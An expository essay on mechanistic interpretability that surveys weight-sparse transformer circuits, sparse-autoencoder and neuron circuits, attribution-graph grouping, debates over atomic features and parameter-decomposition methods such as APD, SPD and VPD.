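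The author expected networks to be easier to understand than computers because automated methods can do a lot of the interpreting and a person wouldn't need to understand as many heuristics at the same time. The author also thought a bag of heuristics should at least be easier to interpret than the original network, but accepted that people might not understand a network even with a perfect decomposition.

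Neither reason fully answers the objection. Automated methods are most useful for labelling individual parts, but every gate in a computer already has a clear label, and the difficulty is in understanding how the gates work together. The second reason could be right, but it depends on how many heuristics a forward pass involves, and the author only guesses at that number.

The commenter suggested making the hypothesis more precise by limiting what counts as a heuristic, with some combination of conditions such as these:

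- It depends on fewer than five heuristics below it and influences fewer than five above it.
- Its inputs and outputs carry at most 30 bits of information.
- We can understand it without referring to more than four others in the same layer.
- The network uses it in fewer than five different ways.
- The network has fewer than 50 layers of heuristics.

A computer would meet the first two conditions, because a logic gate typically has two inputs, outputs one bit and feeds only a few other gates. The limits on reuse and depth matter more, because almost every program uses the gates that add numbers, and a long calculation passes through the same gates billions of times. By contrast, a forward pass in Llama3-8B goes through only 32 layers, though the 80 layers of Llama3-70B could exceed the limit. A model that writes a long answer also takes its own words as input, so a limit that holds for one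 forward pass may not hold for the whole answer.

The arithmetic circuit satisfies some of these conditions. Two numbers up to 300 and a choice of four operations carry less than 19 bits. But the final answer depends on many more than four neurons. The commenter allowed for large groups of parallel heuristics that output the same type of information, so we could treat all the neurons for ranges of results as one unit. This unit would be composite, and researchers would have to test whether an explanation using it was still faithful.

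The author agreed that such limits would make the hypothesis stronger but preferred to do more experiments before choosing any, and conceded that it doesn't yet make many concrete predictions. Another exchange in the comments, about shift ciphers, illustrates the problem. These ciphers move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 is best at decoding shifts of 13, which are common online, but it also does better on small shifts than on large ones. One reader took the better performance on small shifts as evidence for a general procedure that moves letters step by step. The author answered that the same pattern would appear if the model used heuristics that each move a letter by one place and combine only to a limited extent. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, but researchers could look inside a network for a heuristic that turns "a" into "b" and another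 that turns "b" into "c".

### The premise that carries the argument

If an explanation is faithful, complete, minimal and comprehensible, it seems arbitrary to reject it because some of its variables are composite. The tests for these properties measure averages over a chosen set of sentences, so they don't guarantee that the explanation holds for untested inputs, but this limitation applies to circuits made of atomic features too. The claim that networks consist of heuristics adds little, since it fits any network.

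The argument therefore assumes that circuits with composite variables can be comprehensible and still meet the other three requirements. The arithmetic study supports this for individual variables, many of which have clear meanings. It is weaker evidence about how variables combine, because arithmetic neurons mostly add their support for particular answers, which is about the simplest way to combine them. Other behaviours may require longer chains of heuristics, in which each heuristic depends on the results of several others.

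The computer example is also a problem for the atomic-feature standard. Logic gates are a good candidate for the atoms of a digital computer, but a person could not understand the computer from a complete list of them. Engineers understand processors through units such as adders and registers, each made of many gates. They can do this because designers deliberately arranged the gates into these units. No one arranged the parts of a neural network for people to understand, so researchers have to extract circuits from trained networks and see whether people can follow them.

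## Circuits that people have been able to follow

Some of the clearest circuits come from networks trained to have few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. They then looked for the smallest part of each model that could do a simple task, and tried to work out by hand how that part worked.

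### Training with few connections

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron in an MLP layer reads from and writes to every channel of the residual stream (a channel is one of the numbers in the stream). The network can therefore spread a concept over many neurons and channels without penalty. In Gao and colleagues' models, each neuron connects to only a few channels, which discourages such spreading.

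Training starts with all the weights in use. After every update, the procedure keeps the weights that are largest in magnitude in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps fewer and fewer over the first half of training. A weight at zero can return if a later update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end.

This *weight sparsity* differs from the *activation sparsity* of an SAE, where each latent is active on only a few inputs but may still interact with thousands of other latents. *Circuit sparsity* means that most features have no connection to most other features. Weight sparsity guarantees circuit sparsity if we treat the neurons and channels as the features, because a zero weight is a missing connection. Researchers can also train SAEs to have few connections between latents, but setting weights to zero more directly ensures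 that no stray connections remain.

The kind of sparsity affects whether training favours composites, such as a single unit for "blue square". Activation sparsity favours them whenever features occur together, whereas a limit on connections favours whichever variables later neurons can use with the fewest connections. A later neuron that responds to anything blue needs one connection if the layer before it has a unit for "blue", but three if that layer only has units for blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles. A neuron that responds only to blue squares needs one connection if there is a "blue square" unit, but two if "blue" and "square" have separate units.

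To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. They defined the parts of a circuit very finely. A *node* is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single place where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An *edge* is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For each task, they gave every node an on/off switch and trained the switches to reduce

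task loss + k × (number of nodes switched on)

where k sets the price of keeping a node. When a node is off, its activation stays fixed at its average over the training data. Small changes to a switch usually have no effect, which leaves ordinary training with nothing to follow, so the researchers used the slope of a smooth curve in place of the switch's sudden jump. They looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86 percent.

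A sparse model and a dense one predicted Python code equally well, but the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average at any given task loss. The circuits were also necessary, since removing one and leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on its task. Making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions.

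Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the comparison with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks that involve matching pronouns to names. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori also doubts that pruned circuits always match what the full model does, which is a separate question from whether people can read them.

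### Closing a string

Python programmers can put text between single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. Gao and colleagues found a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges that chooses the right mark almost perfectly. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, divides it into four steps:

1. The model represents an opening single quote in one residual channel and an opening double quote in another.
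2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer combine these channels. The "quote detector" is positive for both kinds of quote. The "quote type classifier" is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 finds the opening quote and copies its type.
4. If the copied value is positive, the model predicts a double quote, and if it is negative, a single quote.

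The third step depends on how attention works. The head computes a *key* and a *value* for every token so far, and a *query* for the current token. It gives token i the weight

aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

and outputs the weighted sum of the values, Σ aᵢvᵢ. Here the key comes from the quote detector, the value comes from the type classifier, and the query is always positive. Suppose there are ten tokens, and q·k is 6 at the opening quote and 0 everywhere else. The opening quote then gets a weight of e⁶/(e⁶ + 9), or about 0.98. If its value is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote, and the other tokens have values of zero, the head outputs 0.98 or −0.98. The words inside the string hardly affect the result.

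A person can follow this without deciding which variables are atomic. "Single quote" and "double quote" could be the simple features and "any quote" a composite. But the head needs "any quote" to find the right token, and the type classifier to determine what to copy. If s and d are the strengths of the single and double quotes, the two neurons behave roughly like s + d and d − s, and we could calculate either pair from the other. The network uses both pairs, and the explanation describes how it gets from one to the other.

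Only some of the circuit's nodes had a single meaning when Gao and colleagues checked them on the whole training distribution. The researchers chose the node that receives the head's output as an example because it was one of the clearest. It was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere. The circuit uses only 9 of the 41 edges that connect its two neurons and two attention channels to the rest of the network. The explanation covers what these parts do when the model closes a string, but not what the other 32 edges are for.

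### Counting brackets

A second circuit determines whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. A flat list such as [1, 2, 3] needs one, and a list whose last item is also a list needs two. The model has to track how deeply the brackets are nested, and its circuit does this by taking an average.

The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels. An attention head in layer 2 adds these channels up to detect opening brackets. Its queries are close to zero and its keys are constant, so it gives every token the same weight and averages the detector over the whole text so far. It writes the result to a channel that represents nesting depth. A head in layer 4 then compares the depth with a threshold. If the depth is low, this head puts nearly all its attention on a "sink", an extra option that contributes nothing. If the depth is high, it attends to real tokens and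 makes the double bracket a more likely output.

Anyone who understands these steps can see how to fool the model. In a simplified example, a flat list has one opening bracket in 10 tokens, an average of 0.1, a nested list of the same length has two, an average of 0.2, and the threshold is 0.15. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.1, and we would expect the model to close it with one bracket instead of two. If a comment before the flat list contains an unmatched opening bracket, the average rises to 0.2, and we would expect the model to close the list with two brackets instead of one.

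Gao and colleagues triggered both mistakes. The failure on long lists occurred in both the full model and the pruned circuit, and it closely tracked the strength of the depth channel. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may count brackets in a similar way, although a shared weakness doesn't prove a shared mechanism. The predictions are stronger evidence of understanding than labels would be, because they describe mistakes on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit.

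The depth channel is a readable variable that differs in another way from a feature that is simply present or absent. Another node in this circuit takes three distinct values, for text outside a list, inside a single list and inside a nested list. The failures depend on how strong the signal is, so someone who knew only that the node "detects lists" could not have predicted them.

### A researcher-day for each circuit

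The researchers read these circuits themselves, spending about one researcher-day on each. They removed nodes that the pruning had left behind, labelled the rest, and tested the labels by changing activations. To reduce the bracket circuit to seven nodes and four edges, they also removed 59 attention channels and neurons that seemed redundant, and strengthened two of the remaining signals to compensate.

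Gao and colleagues chose three tasks to examine in this way because the circuits looked simple. They were "confident" about the mechanism for quotes and "reasonably confident" about the one for brackets. In the third task, the model has to track whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. They believe that one attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program gives it a value, and that a later head finds the name and copies the type from there. They called this explanation partial. In the more complex circuits, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also did other jobs.

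The method is difficult to scale to larger models. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save much less work than one would expect from their number. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the abilities of the best dense ones. They also had trouble keeping circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

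One way around this is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. The researchers trained a sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate activations between it and an existing four-layer dense model. On a text with a double-quoted string, they set the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value it would have for a single quote, and sent this change through the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These early results cover only two simple tasks, but they suggest that a circuit in a sparse model can correspond to something in a dense one.

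Circuit size is also a limit, and faster training would not remove it. With nodes as small as single neurons, a circuit for a complex behaviour would be enormous even if every part had a clear meaning. Gao and colleagues suggest that people may need automated help to read such circuits, and that some behaviours of more capable models may have no simple description.

### Explaining one weight at a time

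The circuits above explain a few tasks in networks that do many other things. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead asked whether a single weight has an explanation that holds across the whole training distribution. They set individual weights in MLP layers to zero, one at a time, and recorded where in a large body of text the transformer's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions that might describe those places, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

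To score a function f, they removed the weight everywhere except where f was true. Let L₀ be the model's normal loss, L∅ its loss without the weight, and L_f its loss when the weight works only where f is true:

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L∅ − L₀)

They calculated an *inverse* score in the same way, but kept the weight only where f was false. A good explanation has high recovery and a low inverse, so the overall score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping it only where f is true reduces that increase to 0.0002, the recovery is 0.8. If keeping it only where f is false reduces the increase to 0.0009, the inverse is 0.1. The overall score is then 0.8, above their threshold of 0.75. They also rejected functions that were true for more than half of the tokens, since a function that is always true would have perfect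 recovery.

The strictest test required a weight's function to keep working on ten new samples of text. In Gao and colleagues' model, 15 percent of the nonzero weights passed. In Drori's sparse model, 9.6 percent passed, compared with 1.5 percent in a dense model with the same architecture. In Pythia-70M, an ordinary small language model, 0.4 percent passed. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed.

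Weight sparsity therefore seems to make individual weights much easier to explain, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable explanation. Some of these weights may just need a richer description, since the functions could use only nearby tokens and so could not express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". One weight in the quote-closing circuit scored −0.98 when functions could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could also use the eight tokens before it. The percentages also changed with the language model that wrote the functions, but the order of the four networks did not.

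Results for individual neurons help distinguish "monosemantic" from "atomic". One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model is active on numbers, so a person would probably call it a digit detector. But its nine input weights matter in different cases, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron for verbs of speech has some weights that activate it on "said" or "whispered" and others that suppress it on "thought" or "believed". "Digit detector" may be a good enough label in a circuit that uses only the neuron's output, but to explain how the network computes that output, we would need to look at the individual weights. Even then, the functions attributed to the weights describe when each one matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

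### Circuits of learned features

Most networks have dense weights, so researchers have to find readable variables in them after training. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the outputs of each layer in Pythia-70M and on the residual stream. They then looked for SAE latents that affect whether the model makes a verb agree with its subject.

For example, the model should prefer "is" after "The teacher" and "are" after "The teachers". Let m be its preference for "are" over "is". Inserting each latent's value from the second phrase into a run on the first, one latent at a time, would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects on m from its slope:

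effect ≈ (slope of m with respect to the latent) × (change in the latent)

If the slope is 0.3 and the latent rises from 0 to 2, the estimated effect is 0.6. The slope may change along the way, so they averaged it over ten points between the two values. They also treated the SAEs' reconstruction errors as nodes, because the model may use information that the latents don't capture.

Fewer than 100 of these nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison is uneven because each error node can carry a lot of unexplained information. Paid raters found the latents much easier to interpret than the neurons.

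The circuit that Marks and colleagues read in detail handles sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete" and not with "managers". They sorted its 86 nodes into groups by function. Some latents detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, and others promote the matching verb forms. A second route uses latents that recognise the start of the clause about the managers, and carries the subject's grammatical number past that clause. To keep the labelling manageable, the researchers included only nodes with large effects. A person can follow the main steps of the resulting circuit, but its faithfulness was 0.21, which means it accounts for only about a fifth of the model's performance.

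An experiment called SHIFT tested whether people could use such a circuit. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman. The classifier could therefore learn to detect gender instead of profession, and no training example would reveal the mistake. The researchers found a circuit of 67 latents for the classifier's decisions, read texts that activated each one, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. Many of these related to gender. They removed all 55 and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

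| Classifier | Accuracy on profession (%) | Agreement with gender (%) | Accuracy on worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 latents removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 latents removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on the balanced groups | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The worst group is whichever of the four the classifier got wrong most often, and we would expect a classifier that ignores gender to agree with it 50 percent of the time. Removing the latents nearly eliminated the dependence on gender. The researchers also used balanced test data to find the 55 latents most important for detecting gender, and tried removing those. This gave the same accuracy on profession but lower accuracy on the worst group, so choosing latents by reading them worked at least as well as choosing them with labelled data.

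SHIFT is good evidence that people can act on a circuit without knowing whether its variables are atomic. The researchers only had to decide whether each latent was relevant to profession. A latent for feminine language in biographies of women could combine several simpler features, but all of them would be irrelevant to profession. Atomicity would matter more if a latent responded specifically to female nurses, because removing it would also remove information about nursing. Retraining raised accuracy on the worst group from 76 to 89 percent, perhaps partly by repairing such damage.

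### Circuits of ordinary neurons

Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. They used "neuron" for any single coordinate of a layer's output or of the residual stream. An MLP layer mixes its neurons together before it writes to the stream, so these coordinates are mixtures of neurons in the usual sense. The result therefore may not show that dense networks need learned features.

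*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) repeated the agreement tasks with the neurons inside the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special in a way that the axes of the residual stream are not. Circuits made of these neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP output.

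Circuits made of neurons were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits until Arora and colleagues changed how they estimated effects. Their new method treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear around the current input when it calculates gradients, so one backward pass is enough. They then tested the chosen neurons in the original model. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the circuits were as small as those made of SAE latents.

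Researchers may therefore not need an SAE to find a small set of variables that controls a behaviour. Using neurons also avoids the SAE's reconstruction error, because neurons are part of the model. But a small circuit made of neurons can still contain polysemantic ones, and researchers can know which neurons matter without knowing how they interact. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80 percent faithfulness when they selected connections as well as neurons. They acknowledge that reasonably comprehensive circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

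### Merging variables by hand

Merging variables that seem to do the same job can make a large circuit readable. This is a normal step in reading *attribution graphs*, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). *Circuit Tracing* replaces a language model's MLP layers with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a network that learns to imitate those layers using sparse latents. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and later ones. For a given prompt, the graph shows which latents are active and how strongly each affects the others and the model's answer.

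Gao and colleagues point out that these graphs don't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do, and that the connections between latents are noisy when we consider all prompts at once. Researchers get clean circuits by drawing a separate graph for each prompt, but they still have to sort the latents into *supernodes*, groups they treat as single variables.

Arora and colleagues did the same with neurons for the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their automatic method found 257 important neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. A language model had written descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". A person can easily follow this circuit, in which the model gets from Dallas to Texas,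 combines Texas with the request for a capital, and answers "Austin".

To test the groups, the researchers strengthened or weakened all the neurons in one group at a time. For every group except "state", this changed the model's answer in a way that fitted the label. For instance, weakening "Texas" made the model name the capital of another state. In most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of just one neuron in "say a capital" could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital.

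These experiments support the labels, but the circuit includes only 23 of the 257 neurons, and the researchers chose those 23 partly because they were easy to describe. The six groups match those in an earlier attribution graph of a different model. This could mean both models solve the problem the same way, but the researchers knew the earlier groups when they sorted the neurons. The labels are also approximate, since one of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston.

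Merging variables can also hide differences between them. Suppose a "Texas" group contains two latents, f₁ and f₂, which together change the score of "Austin" by

3f₁ + f₂

A reader merges them into a single variable g = f₁ + f₂. If f₁ is 2 and f₂ is 0, the score rises by 6. If f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 2, it rises by only 2, although g is 2 in both cases. No single connection from g to "Austin" can reproduce both results. A single connection would work if the two latents had the same effect or were always active in the same proportion. On a single prompt, we can always choose a connection strength that gives the right answer, so a group that works well in one attribution graph may fail in another.

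Merging is therefore acceptable under the circuit standard, but it creates a new explanation that researchers have to test. Gao and colleagues ran such a test when they simplified the bracket circuit. Layers 2 and 3 both wrote to the depth channel, and their contributions rose and fell together. Removing layer 3's contribution raised the model's loss on its training data by 0.004 per token. Replacing it with a multiple of layer 2's contribution, plus a constant, raised the loss by only 0.0007. Most of what layer 3 added was a copy of a signal that the circuit already had. They warn that merging nodes without such checks can conceal superposition.

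Merging latents can bring an explanation closer to the network's atomic features or move it further away. If an SAE has split one feature into several latents, merging them brings the explanation closer. The latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday", for example, could belong together as parts of the circle of weekdays. But if the network uses the latents for different purposes, merging them produces a composite, which makes the circuit easier to follow but less atomic. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by changing the whole group at once. They would have to change one latent at a time and compare the effects on several prompts.

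Grouping takes a lot of time, and researchers have started to automate it. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* describes a method that asks a language model to group latents or neurons using their descriptions. On questions like the one about Dallas, it produced a group for the intermediate state in 97 of 100 prompts, and its groups scored as well as those made by people on automated tests of interpretability. A language model can therefore find the group that a person would expect, but latents or neurons with similar descriptions can still have different effects. The method in *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* also uses the latents' activity on other prompts, which could reveal some differences that the descriptions miss.

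People would probably still need to group atomic features, as they group a computer's logic gates, but a complete set of features would make it easier to check what a group leaves out. The circuit for Dallas suggests that researchers can form useful groups without such a set. They built the circuit from ordinary neurons and could still predict the effect of changing most of its groups.

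## Whether features can be identified before the circuits that use them

Researchers found most of these circuits by first choosing a set of variables, such as neurons or SAE latents, and then looking for the connections between them. On a third view, the right variables are whichever ones make the network's computation simplest to describe, so researchers can't identify them before looking at the circuits that use them.

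### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

Lucius Bushnaq, who works on interpretability at Goodfire, supports this position with an imaginary language model. The model has a feature for each of 1,000 animals, and each feature has its own direction. But all these directions lie in a space of only 50 dimensions, whose axes stand for attributes such as size, furriness and tail length. An elephant is therefore one setting of the 50 attributes.

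Some of the model's circuits respond to animals, such as one that looks up facts about elephants. Others respond to attributes, such as one that might use furriness to predict that an animal in the room will cause problems for people with allergies. The model uses the same direction for the size of animals, houses and economies, so circuits that have nothing to do with animals also use the size attribute.

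An SAE describes an activation as a sum of feature directions, and here there are two such sums. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the animal directions, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the attribute directions, the activation a is both

a = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₁₀₀₀f₁₀₀₀

and

a = b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ + … + b₅₀t₅₀

Each sum already accounts for the whole activation. A dictionary with all 1,050 features at their full strengths would give 2a.

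Halving the strengths fixes the total but causes another problem, which we can see with two attributes and one animal. Let s be the direction for size and u the direction for furriness, both of length 1 and at right angles, and let the direction for "bear" be f = 0.8s + 0.6u. When the model represents a bear, a = f. A circuit that looks for bears reads f·a = 1, and a circuit that looks for size reads s·a = 0.8. With all three directions in the dictionary, we could write

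a = 0.5f + 0.4s + 0.3u

This reconstructs the activation perfectly, but none of the coefficients equals the value a circuit reads. The bear circuit also appears to depend on all three latents, which contribute 0.5, 0.32 and 0.18 to the value it reads.

Choosing only one set of features doesn't solve the problem either. If the dictionary contains only animals, a circuit that reads size has a small connection to each of the 1,000 animals, and together these connections matter. If it contains only attributes, the circuit that looks up elephants has 50 connections. A typical attribute has a strength of about 1/√50, or 0.14, in the elephant direction, so it supplies only about 2 percent of the circuit's reading. Either choice makes some circuits look complicated, even though each circuit reads a single direction.

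Several people objected that the attributes are the base units and the animals are combinations of them, like the latent for blue squares. The model can't represent an elephant apart from its attributes, so it couldn't tell a small, pink, furry elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. On this view, a real elephant feature would need its own direction, and a good dictionary should contain the attributes but not the animals.

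Bushnaq accepted that this model cannot represent an elephant without its attributes. He replied that even if people call the attributes base units, the model still has circuits that respond to elephants, and these are very hard to recognise in a description made only of attributes. Every feature is also a combination of neurons, but nobody takes this as a reason to describe everything in terms of neurons.

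One critic imagined training the model further, so that it learned a new attribute, such as whether an animal's name scores well in Scrabble. Older circuits would still detect the old combination of attributes, while newer ones would detect one that included the Scrabble score. Bushnaq thought that a good tool should report two related but distinct elephant features. He added that the same can happen in an ordinary model whose elephant direction shifts during training.

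The critics are right that "elephant" is composite, but that makes the example a problem for the atomic-feature standard. Someone with a complete list of atoms would struggle to read a circuit that is obvious when described using the composite. The example is also a problem for anyone who chooses a single dictionary for a whole layer and then looks for circuits. The example is invented, but Bushnaq guesses that such cases are common, because separate circuits have little reason to share a set of variables.

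### What a layer's activations leave out

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes a more general case. It distinguishes features of the activations, which capture statistical patterns in a layer, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. One way to define features of the model is to choose the variables that give the simplest diagram of the whole network, with the fewest connections and a separate region for each job. An SAE trained on one layer searches only for features of the activations.

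The latents a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns can differ from the features the network uses, because activations inherit patterns from the data. Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and treats them as unrelated, although every example in the data lies on a complicated curve. The activations will reflect the curve, and an SAE may learn latents for different stretches of it, even though the network doesn't use the curve.

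Activations also contain by-products of the network's own calculations. The post's example is a layer that uses ten neurons to approximate x². The next layer uses only one direction in the resulting ten-dimensional space, and nothing in the activations marks that direction as special. A layer that computes the size of x, ignoring its sign, shows the same thing with two neurons:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

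For x = 3 the activations are (3, 0), and for x = −3 they are (0, 3). An SAE would learn one latent for positive numbers and one for negative numbers, each with a clear meaning and never active together. But the next layer uses only the sum of the two neurons, so it discards the distinction between the two latents. In a large layer with tens of thousands of such calculations in superposition, many latents could look meaningful and still have confusing connections to the next layer.

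In the small example, we can find the direction the network uses by looking at the next layer. The derivative of the output with respect to each neuron's activation is 1, which gives the direction (1, 1). A commenter found that this kind of calculation also identifies the right direction in the x² example.

Another commenter thought the problem was less serious. They argued that if an SAE has latents for "red square" and "red circle", and red things are always one or the other, we can add up the two latents' effects on later layers to get the effect of "red". The post's defenders replied that the same argument would justify using neurons, since we can combine those in the right way too. They wrote that working out which combinations matter to later layers is "the whole job of a decomposition". The commenter is right that composite latents can give the correct effects. But we only learn which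 latents to add up by studying the circuits downstream, which is what the post recommends.

Some existing tools already use information from beyond a single layer. Transcoders learn to imitate an MLP layer. In *end-to-end* training, researchers replace activations with a dictionary's reconstruction and train the dictionary to keep the network's final output the same. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* describes both as improvements but doubts that any public method in its basic form handles all of the examples. If an MLP layer only rotates the curve in the data, a transcoder can still divide the curve into short stretches before and after the rotation. If several layers pass coloured shapes along unchanged, sparsity still favours one latent for each combination of colour and shape.

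Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, provide some evidence that transcoders do better than SAEs. They trained a five-layer language model on simple stories, with wide MLP layers in which only the most active neurons can fire. This pushed individual neurons to specialise, which gave the researchers known units to look for. The directions that transcoders learned had a 52.6 percent higher cosine similarity to the neurons' own directions than those that SAEs learned. The comparison is biased towards transcoders, though, because they have the same form as these unusual MLP layers, with many units and few of them active.

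When a commenter suggested that the post had no conclusive argument against starting from activations, one of its defenders agreed and pointed to the word "may" in the title. The examples show that a layer's activations don't determine which features the network uses. They leave open how often a dictionary trained on activations gets those features wrong in practice, and whether researchers could start with one and correct it later.

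### Knowledge without a feature

The animals and the coloured shapes are at least explicit features, in that the network has a direction for each. Smith, who objected to the plan to list every feature, doubts that all of a network's knowledge is explicit. He suggests that circuits may come first, and that features are sometimes just a residue of computation that represents its subject only *tacitly*. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it behaves according to the rule but has no variable that represents it.

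Smith takes the distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and illustrates it with chess. A player deciding on a move probably has some mental representation of the board, but still has to choose a move on that mental board. If every step required another explicit representation, the explanation would never end. At some point, the player must have mechanisms that produce legal knight moves without consulting a statement of how knights move.

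The same issue arises when researchers say that a network recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature". This description covers where the network represents the result, but not how it computes it. The feature might respond to any letter of the Arabic alphabet, or it might depend on grammar, and we would need to examine the circuit that produces it to find out. How the network then uses the feature matters too. In small Pythia models, Smith noticed that some latents track whether a noun is singular or plural in a particular circuit, but seem to have a more specific meaning judging by the texts that activate them most. He concludes that a feature's meaning depends on its use in the network.

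This is a good argument that features can't be the whole explanation, because something has to compute them and something has to use them. It is a weaker argument that important knowledge lacks explicit features, because that is an empirical question. But if Smith is right that some of it has none, researchers who start with a dictionary of features will miss it. To find that knowledge, they would have to look for the mechanisms directly.

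### Dividing up the weights

*Parameter decomposition* is an attempt to do this. A network's weights, also called its parameters, contain its whole computation. If researchers could split the weights into simple pieces that each do one job, they could infer the features from the directions each piece reads and writes. In Bushnaq's example, one piece would read the elephant direction and another the size direction. The pieces have to add up to the weights instead of the activations, so using both pieces doesn't count anything twice.

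Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It treats all of the weights as one long list of numbers, θ, and looks for components that are lists of the same length:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

APD trains the components to meet three conditions. They should add up to the original weights, which Braun and colleagues call faithfulness. This is stricter than the faithfulness of a circuit, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. Each input should require as few components as possible. And each component should be simple, involving as little computational machinery as possible.

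The toy model of superposition that stores five features as a pentagon shows what such components look like. Its weight matrix W has one column per feature, so W is the sum of five matrices that each keep one column and have zeros elsewhere. When only one feature is present, its matrix gives almost the same output as W. Each matrix is *rank-one*, meaning that it reads from one direction and writes to one direction. Standard matrix factorization methods could find at most two components, because the model stores the features in only two dimensions.

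APD finds components without knowing them in advance. It again uses slopes to estimate how much each component affects the output on a given input, then runs the network with only the most influential ones. Training adjusts the components until this reduced network matches the original, and a penalty on their ranks keeps them simple.

On the pentagon, APD recovered columns with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true ones, although they were about 11 percent too short. Braun and colleagues also trained a network to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so each neuron had to contribute to several functions. APD found a component for each function. When the researchers ablated half of the components, the output barely changed if they spared the ones for the current input, but the error was large if they did not. When they split the 50 neurons between two layers, single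 components spanned both layers, though more of them mixed two functions.

These experiments show that the approach can work on networks whose functions can't each be assigned to a single neuron. But the researchers knew the right answers in advance, and APD often needed extensive adjustment of its settings to find them. With a real language model, researchers wouldn't know the right answers, so they wouldn't know when to stop adjusting. APD is also computationally demanding, because every component can be as large as the network.

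Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, called APD impractical for these reasons and proposed a more scalable successor, SPD. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes the two main changes. SPD works with rank-one pieces called *subcomponents*, which take much less memory, and it trains a small network to predict which of them each input needs, instead of always keeping a fixed number. It tests these predictions by randomly weakening the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents. In toy models with known mechanisms, SPD's developers found that it did not use extra subcomponents when they made more available.

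### Mechanisms in a language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method, VPD, rewrites each weight matrix as

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

where each subcomponent reads the direction v and writes the direction u. For every token, a separate network gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1. The model should then produce nearly the same output when the subcomponent runs at any strength between g and 1. If g is 0, we can turn the subcomponent off, leave it on or choose anything in between.

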